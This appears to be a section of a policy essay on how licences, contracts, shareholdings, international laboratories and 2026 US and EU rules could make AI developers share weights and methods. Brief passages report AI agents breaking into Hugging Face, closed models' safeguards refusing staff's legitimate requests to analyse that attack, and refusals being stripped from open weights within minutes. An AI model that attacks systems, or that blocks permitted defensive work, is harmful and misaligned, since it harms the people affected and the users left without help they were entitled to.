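Lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers weights, and the question seems to be largely untested in court. American copyright protects only the work of a human author, and a computer sets the weights. Effort alone isn't enough to earn protection, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that copyright did not cover the plain listings in a telephone directory, however hard the publisher had worked to collect them. A developer can argue that its staff chose the data and the settings, much as a photographer chooses the scene and leaves the camera to record it. The comparison is imperfect, because a photographer has a fair idea of how the picture will look, while nobody can predict the value of any weight.

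Without copyright, a developer could still set conditions by contract, as Celera did with its genome data. But a contract binds only the people who accept it, and a developer of free software has to let people pass on copies. Once one person had posted the weights without the contract, others could download that copy without agreeing to the conditions.

If courts upheld copyleft on weights, an ordinary copyleft licence would still apply only when a company distributed a modified model, not when it sold access to one. Under the Affero GPL, a company that trained the weights further and sold access to the result would have to offer its users the source of the new version. But it might give them only the new weights, arguing that these are the preferred form for making changes, and keep its data and method secret.

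Neither licence covers private use, which matters most in a race to strong AI. At least one other licence, the Reciprocal Public License, requires organisations to publish modified versions that they use internally, apart from personal use and experiments on the software itself. The Open Source Initiative approved it, but the GNU Project rejects it as non-free, partly because of this requirement. Requiring developers to publish the versions they use privately therefore means giving up a freedom that the free software movement considers essential.

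A breach is easy to prove only if the company publishes its model. Further training usually leaves most of the weights close to their old values, so anyone can check by comparing the two files. If the company only sells access, the original developer has to guess from the model's answers whether it was built on theirs. If it uses the model privately, outsiders may never see those answers.

Distillation makes enforcement even harder. A company can download a copyleft model, have it write millions of answers, and train a closed model on them. The closed model contains none of the original weights, and the GNU Project explains that a program's licence doesn't normally cover what the program produces. Meta's early Llama licences forbade people to use Llama's output to improve other language models, but a free licence could not include that contractual restriction. It would also have been hard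 to police. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot in July 2026 of distilling one of Anthropic's models to train Kimi K3. Customers could reach that model only through accounts, whereas people who run downloaded weights on their own machines leave the developer no account records.

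A more practical objection is that companies can avoid copyleft models by using permissively licensed ones. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, 81% of Chinese open-weight releases with more than 20 billion weights carry one of two permissive licences, compared with 29% of American ones. Companies accepted copyleft in Linux despite having permissive alternatives, but they benefited from the maintenance others did on the shared kernel. A copyleft model would need to offer a similar benefit and be good enough for companies to choose it over a free Chinese model with no conditions.

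### Publishing after a delay

A developer may accept a duty to publish in a year more readily than a duty to publish today, because the delay lets it keep most of its timing advantage. HashiCorp's licence works like this, as do embargoes on security flaws, though their delays are much shorter.

How much a delay harms everyone else depends on how much the hidden result speeds up research. If it multiplies its owner's research speed by k, then over a delay of T months the owner does (k − 1)T months' more research than it otherwise would have. With a twelve-month delay, that is four extra months if k is 4/3 and two extra years if k is 3. A limit that seems reasonable for today's methods could therefore let a developer win outright with a later method, and that developer would have the most reason to ask for a longer delay just when others most needed a shorter one.

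The leading laboratories have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against theft and distillation. The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, proposes that laboratories using the safe harbour should in return have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators have checked the models' risks. The public could easily see whether a laboratory had released a model on time.

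The paper concedes that the models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and harmless to the laboratories' own business, and that few models may meet all three conditions. The delay before release would also have to be short. The paper cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that the best Chinese open models are only four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking tasks, compared with six to ten months in 2025. If the gap is similar on other tasks, an American model released a year late would attract few users. A laboratory could also decline the trade if it valued secrecy more than legal protection.

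Another proposal, *Position* (2025), would require developers to release only a small "analog" of each leading model, after a set delay to deal with security concerns. Outsiders could then study how the large model was likely to behave without getting its full abilities. The proposal relies on evidence that findings from small models carry over to large ones. They often do, but not always, as Marin found. Regulators could check the analog's size and release date, and enforce the rule through existing laws such as export control law, but they would find it harder to check whether the developer had left its best method out of the analog.

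Both proposals concern weights. Nobody has a comparably simple test for whether a developer published a method late, because outsiders don't know when the developer found it.

### Sharing only safety findings

Developers could agree to share what they learn about making AI safe while keeping their other methods secret, as Bostrom recommends. A selfish developer should often accept this. In Strevens's models, sharing doesn't change who is likely to win if it speeds everyone up equally, and a finding that only improves safety speeds nobody up. Sharing such a finding also makes a rival less likely to have an accident, which could lead to restrictions on the whole industry or do much worse damage.

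Suppose a serious accident at developer B would cost developer A 1,000, and A has found a safeguard that would cut the chance of such an accident from 5% to 3%. Sharing it gains A 20 on average. Now suppose the safeguard also makes B's model more useful, and so raises B's chance of winning a prize worth 5,000 by one percentage point at A's expense. Sharing then also loses A 50 on average, which is more than the 20 it gains, so A does better by keeping the safeguard to itself.

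Many safety findings are of this second kind. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, hoping it would help with goals that nobody can write down precisely. OpenAI later used the method to make its language models follow instructions, and it became an essential part of ChatGPT. Tools for seeing how a model works internally can help engineers improve it as well as find hidden faults. A rival learns what is possible even from a test for dangerous abilities.

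A developer that wants to withhold a finding can say that it is mainly about capability, and an outside referee would have to see the finding to disagree. The developer can also just not mention it. Developers can partly remedy this by testing each other's models, since a tester may discover a flaw that the developer knew about and didn't disclose.

OpenAI and Anthropic ran such tests on each other's models in 2025. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that they tested only models already on the market, and suggests that they may have avoided unreleased ones for fear of attention from regulators. It lists agreements to pause development as a possible form of deeper cooperation, but these would carry more legal risk because antitrust authorities usually object when competitors agree to hold back what they sell.

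According to Just Security, the law is too unclear for a company's lawyers to let its researchers simply contact their counterparts elsewhere about security problems, and the legal work is especially burdensome for small firms. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes similar worries and cites a request by Anthropic for guidance on what cooperation regulators would allow. It's hard to know how much of this reluctance comes from fear of the law, since a company that didn't want to share could use the law as a respectable excuse. Clear guidance would remove that excuse, but it would not make anyone share the safeguard in the second half of the example.

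### A stake in the rival's success

All these arrangements depend on finding out whether a developer has hidden something. Another approach is to make hiding less profitable. Bostrom suggests that competitors could own each other's shares, set up joint research ventures, pledge to collaborate, or endorse the principle that advanced AI should serve only the common good. OpenAI's promise to assist another project was a pledge to collaborate.

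Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause in 2020. A company signs a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous relative to the world economy. Signing costs almost nothing, because most companies expect never to pay.

In the earlier example of two equally fast developers, A gains by hiding its first result if the second reward, c₂, is more than twice the first, c₁. Suppose that whoever wins stage two must give away a share s of c₂. If the money goes to the public, A gains by hiding when

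c₂ > 2c₁/(1 − s).

If the money goes to the loser of the race, A gains by hiding when

c₂ > 2c₁/(1 − 2s).

| Share of the final prize given away | A hides if c₂/c₁ exceeds (public is paid) | A hides if c₂/c₁ exceeds (loser is paid) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 2 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 25% | 2.7 | 4 |
| 40% | 3.3 | 10 |
| 49% | 3.9 | 100 |

Paying the loser discourages secrecy better than paying the public, because hiding its result makes A less likely to lose and receive the payment. If the final prize is a hundred times the first reward, the winner would have to give 98% of the prize to the public, or 49% to the loser, to discourage secrecy. A windfall clause that pays for public goods may be a good way to share the benefits of AI, but it would do little to keep research open at the percentages a company might accept.

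Shares in a rival have a different effect, since they cover the first reward as well as the last. If each developer owns a share s of the other, A's gain from hiding is

(1 − 2s)(c₂/4 − c₁/2).

A still gains by hiding whenever c₂ is more than twice c₁, but it gains less. When c₁ is 1 and c₂ is 10, the gain is 2 with no shares, 1 if each owns a quarter of the other, and 0.4 if each owns 40%. Small benefits of openness could then be enough to make A publish. Help from outsiders would have to be worth 2 to A with no shares, but only about 0.67 with 40% stakes.

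In practice, stakes between competitors are usually smaller, and only one company owns part of the other. Google has invested heavily in Anthropic while competing with it, and both companies still keep the weights of their leading models secret. Large mutual holdings would also alarm antitrust authorities, because companies that profit from each other's success have less reason to compete on price.

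The most serious objection is that shares and contracts are worth something only while courts can enforce them, and Hibbard feared that the owner of a superintelligent machine might be beyond anyone's control. Developers have to decide whether to share long before that point, while courts still work, but a developer that expected its rival to break the contract after winning would discount the promised payment from the start. The arrangement is therefore more convincing if the winner, however large the prize, would still be subject to the law.

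In a joint venture, both parent companies own the results from the beginning, so neither can gain by hiding them. But each can still keep its best people and ideas out of the venture, and the other would have trouble proving it.

### A single international laboratory

Governments could jointly fund one laboratory that works for all of them. People often compare this idea to CERN, the European physics laboratory, whose founding convention of 1953 excludes military work and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. An AI laboratory with the same rules would come close to open development, and any company could use its results without contributing.

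In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban such work everywhere else but still allow more specialised AI. The consortium would be highly secure and closed to outsiders, and would distribute the benefits of its systems fairly among its members.

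Researchers in a laboratory like this would have no competing developer to hide results from. Countries would also have less reason to race if they expected a fair share of the benefits no matter who made the discovery. But the public would get the benefits but not the designs, so MAGIC would replace many secretive developers with one, which Hibbard would presumably have objected to.

A member could cheat by training a strong AI in secret. Inspectors would be more likely to detect this than an unpublished method, because large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity. Detection would be harder if better methods reduced the number of chips needed. Members might also send the consortium their second-best researchers, or copy its weights for a national project.

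The main difficulty is getting countries to agree to the ban, a question Hausenloy and colleagues left aside. The public genome project's funders could enforce the Bermuda Principles through their grants, but no government has similar power over both the American and the Chinese companies that lead in AI. A weaker version, in which a joint laboratory competes with everyone else, would be easier to start. But the laboratory would have the same reasons for secrecy as any other competitor, unless its members were content for it to come second.

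### What governments can reward or require

The European Union's AI Act slightly rewards openness. The developer of a general-purpose model normally has to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. It is exempt if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, along with information about the model's architecture and use. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) adds that a developer can't claim the exemption for a product it charges for.

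The exemption doesn't cover models that pose a "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations does. By the rule of thumb used earlier, Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ operations and Marin's largest model about five times as many. Both are below that threshold, but a strong AI would almost certainly be above it. European law therefore gives developers a reason to open modest models but not the most powerful ones.

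Governments also disagree about what counts as open. Qiu and colleagues note that under Singapore's framework, developers are expected to supply all the code, documentation and data needed to retrain the model, while an American bill mentioned open-source models without defining them.

Their own paper is about where to draw this line. A regulator sets a threshold of openness, θ, between 0 and 1, and a penalty, p, for any model below it. The penalty could be a fine or the cost of extra paperwork. A developer then chooses how open to make its model, and a second company adapts the model for a particular use. Opening the model makes it cheaper to adapt, but the developer collects less of the income. It keeps the model closed if

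p < θ[(δ − ε − c)α₁ + α₀].

Here δ is the developer's share of the income from a closed model, ε is what it gains in reputation from an open one, and c is the cost of running the model for customers. The quality of the model is α₀ when the developer finishes it and α₁ after the second company has adapted it. The penalty has to exceed what the developer would lose by meeting the standard. This loss is larger when the standard is stricter or the model is better.

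Suppose a developer earns 50 from a closed model and would earn 30 if it opened the model enough to meet the standard. If the penalty for staying closed is 10, the developer pays it and keeps the model closed, because it still earns 40. If the penalty is 25, it opens the model. If the regulator raises the standard so far that the developer would lose 5 overall by complying, the developer keeps the model closed when the penalty is below 50 and takes it off the market when the penalty is higher.

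Qiu and colleagues find that regulation can benefit both the developer of an AI model and the company that adapts it when the original model is weak, because the adapting company then improves it a great deal. When the original model is strong, regulation can at most move income from the developer to the adapting company. They warn that developers of strong models may treat a fixed penalty as a business expense. Their economic model includes only one developer, with no rival to overtake it and no danger from misuse, so it probably understates the penalty needed in a race. Saving some paperwork would not persuade a company to give away a decisive lead, and a regulator would have trouble finding a method that the company had never mentioned.

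### American restrictions and the open-weights letter

A government can quickly change the value of openness without passing a law, as the United States did in 2026. In early June the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep non-Americans from using its most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company couldn't easily screen its users, so it took both models offline, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. OpenAI then agreed to let the government approve every customer for GPT-5.6.

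Businesses that had relied on these models became more interested in open weights, which no company or government can switch off. Dawn reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. Most of that period came before the restrictions, so price must explain much of the fall. Still, a developer that sells only closed access now has to convince customers that the access will last, which gives it a new commercial reason to release weights.

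The government was also considering action against Chinese open-weight models. SiliconANGLE reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the White House could impose sanctions on their developers. On 24 July Nvidia responded to the debate with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its 25 signatories included Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, and PPC Land soon counted 77. The signatories admitted that nobody can recall released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that people defending computer systems need AI as capable as the attackers'.

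That same month, for example, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and the safeguards on leading closed models blocked its staff's requests for help analysing the attack. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model they could run on their own servers, according to the Manhattan Institute.

The signatories asked the government for more computing for start-ups and researchers, shared training data and tools, and no premature restrictions. None promised to release a model, though several, most obviously Nvidia, would profit if others did. Google and OpenAI signed later, but both keep their best models closed. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only leading laboratory to decline.

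In a post on Anthropic's website on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had never called for a ban on open weights and that open models without dangerous abilities were a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open models would not stop criminals or a hostile army. He instead wanted to keep advanced chips out of China, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disagreed with the letter's view that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that in biology, someone might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while the defence against it would take years.

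Critics suspected a commercial motive. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that closed laboratories stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones, and quotes David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, who worries that safety rules could entrench the largest companies. The first two of Amodei's measures would certainly hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, but that doesn't make his argument about biology wrong. He would also exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities.

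Compulsory tests might still amount to a ban on releasing the strongest weights. A closed model can pass because it refuses dangerous requests, but anyone who downloads an open model can remove the refusals, in some cases within minutes. A writer at Tech Policy Press acknowledges this while arguing that the government's reviews should cover open models too. A sensible tester would remove the refusals first, as OpenAI in effect did with gpt-oss, and a very capable model might then fail however carefully its developer had trained it. Amodei points to research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in separable parts, which might make open weights safer. If that works, the tests would block fewer open releases.

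### What Congress is considering

Government review of new models is still formally voluntary. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes an executive order of 2 June that lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. A bill that two House members introduced on 10 November would make such reviews compulsory. The National Security Agency would have 30 days to examine a model, or 60 with an extension, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before release. Another bill would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices.

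A rule requiring review before release would be awkward for a project that works in public, like Marin, because the weights of a model in training change constantly. If the rule covered such a project, its staff might have to withhold their strongest work from the public while officials examined it.

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would encourage openness instead. Representative Gabe Evans, a Republican, introduced it on 27 August, and a House subcommittee approved it on 1 September, according to a press release from his office, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026). The Commerce Department would look for obstacles to the use of American open models and try to remove them. It would also assess the risks of models from hostile countries and publish comparisons with American ones. Under the bill's definition, only models from American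 developers would qualify for support.

The Act might increase demand for open models, which would help companies that sell chips or hosting. As Evans's office describes it, the Act would neither pay nor require developers to publish, so it would have little effect on a developer tempted to hide a valuable result.

The bill may not become law in any case. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026) lists it as still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and it will expire if it hasn't passed when a new Congress begins in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. Evans or another member would have to reintroduce the bill and persuade a Democratic majority that has promised voters closer oversight of AI companies. Industry is still lobbying for open weights, which the Business Software Alliance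 said lower the cost of AI across the economy, according to *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2 December 2026).
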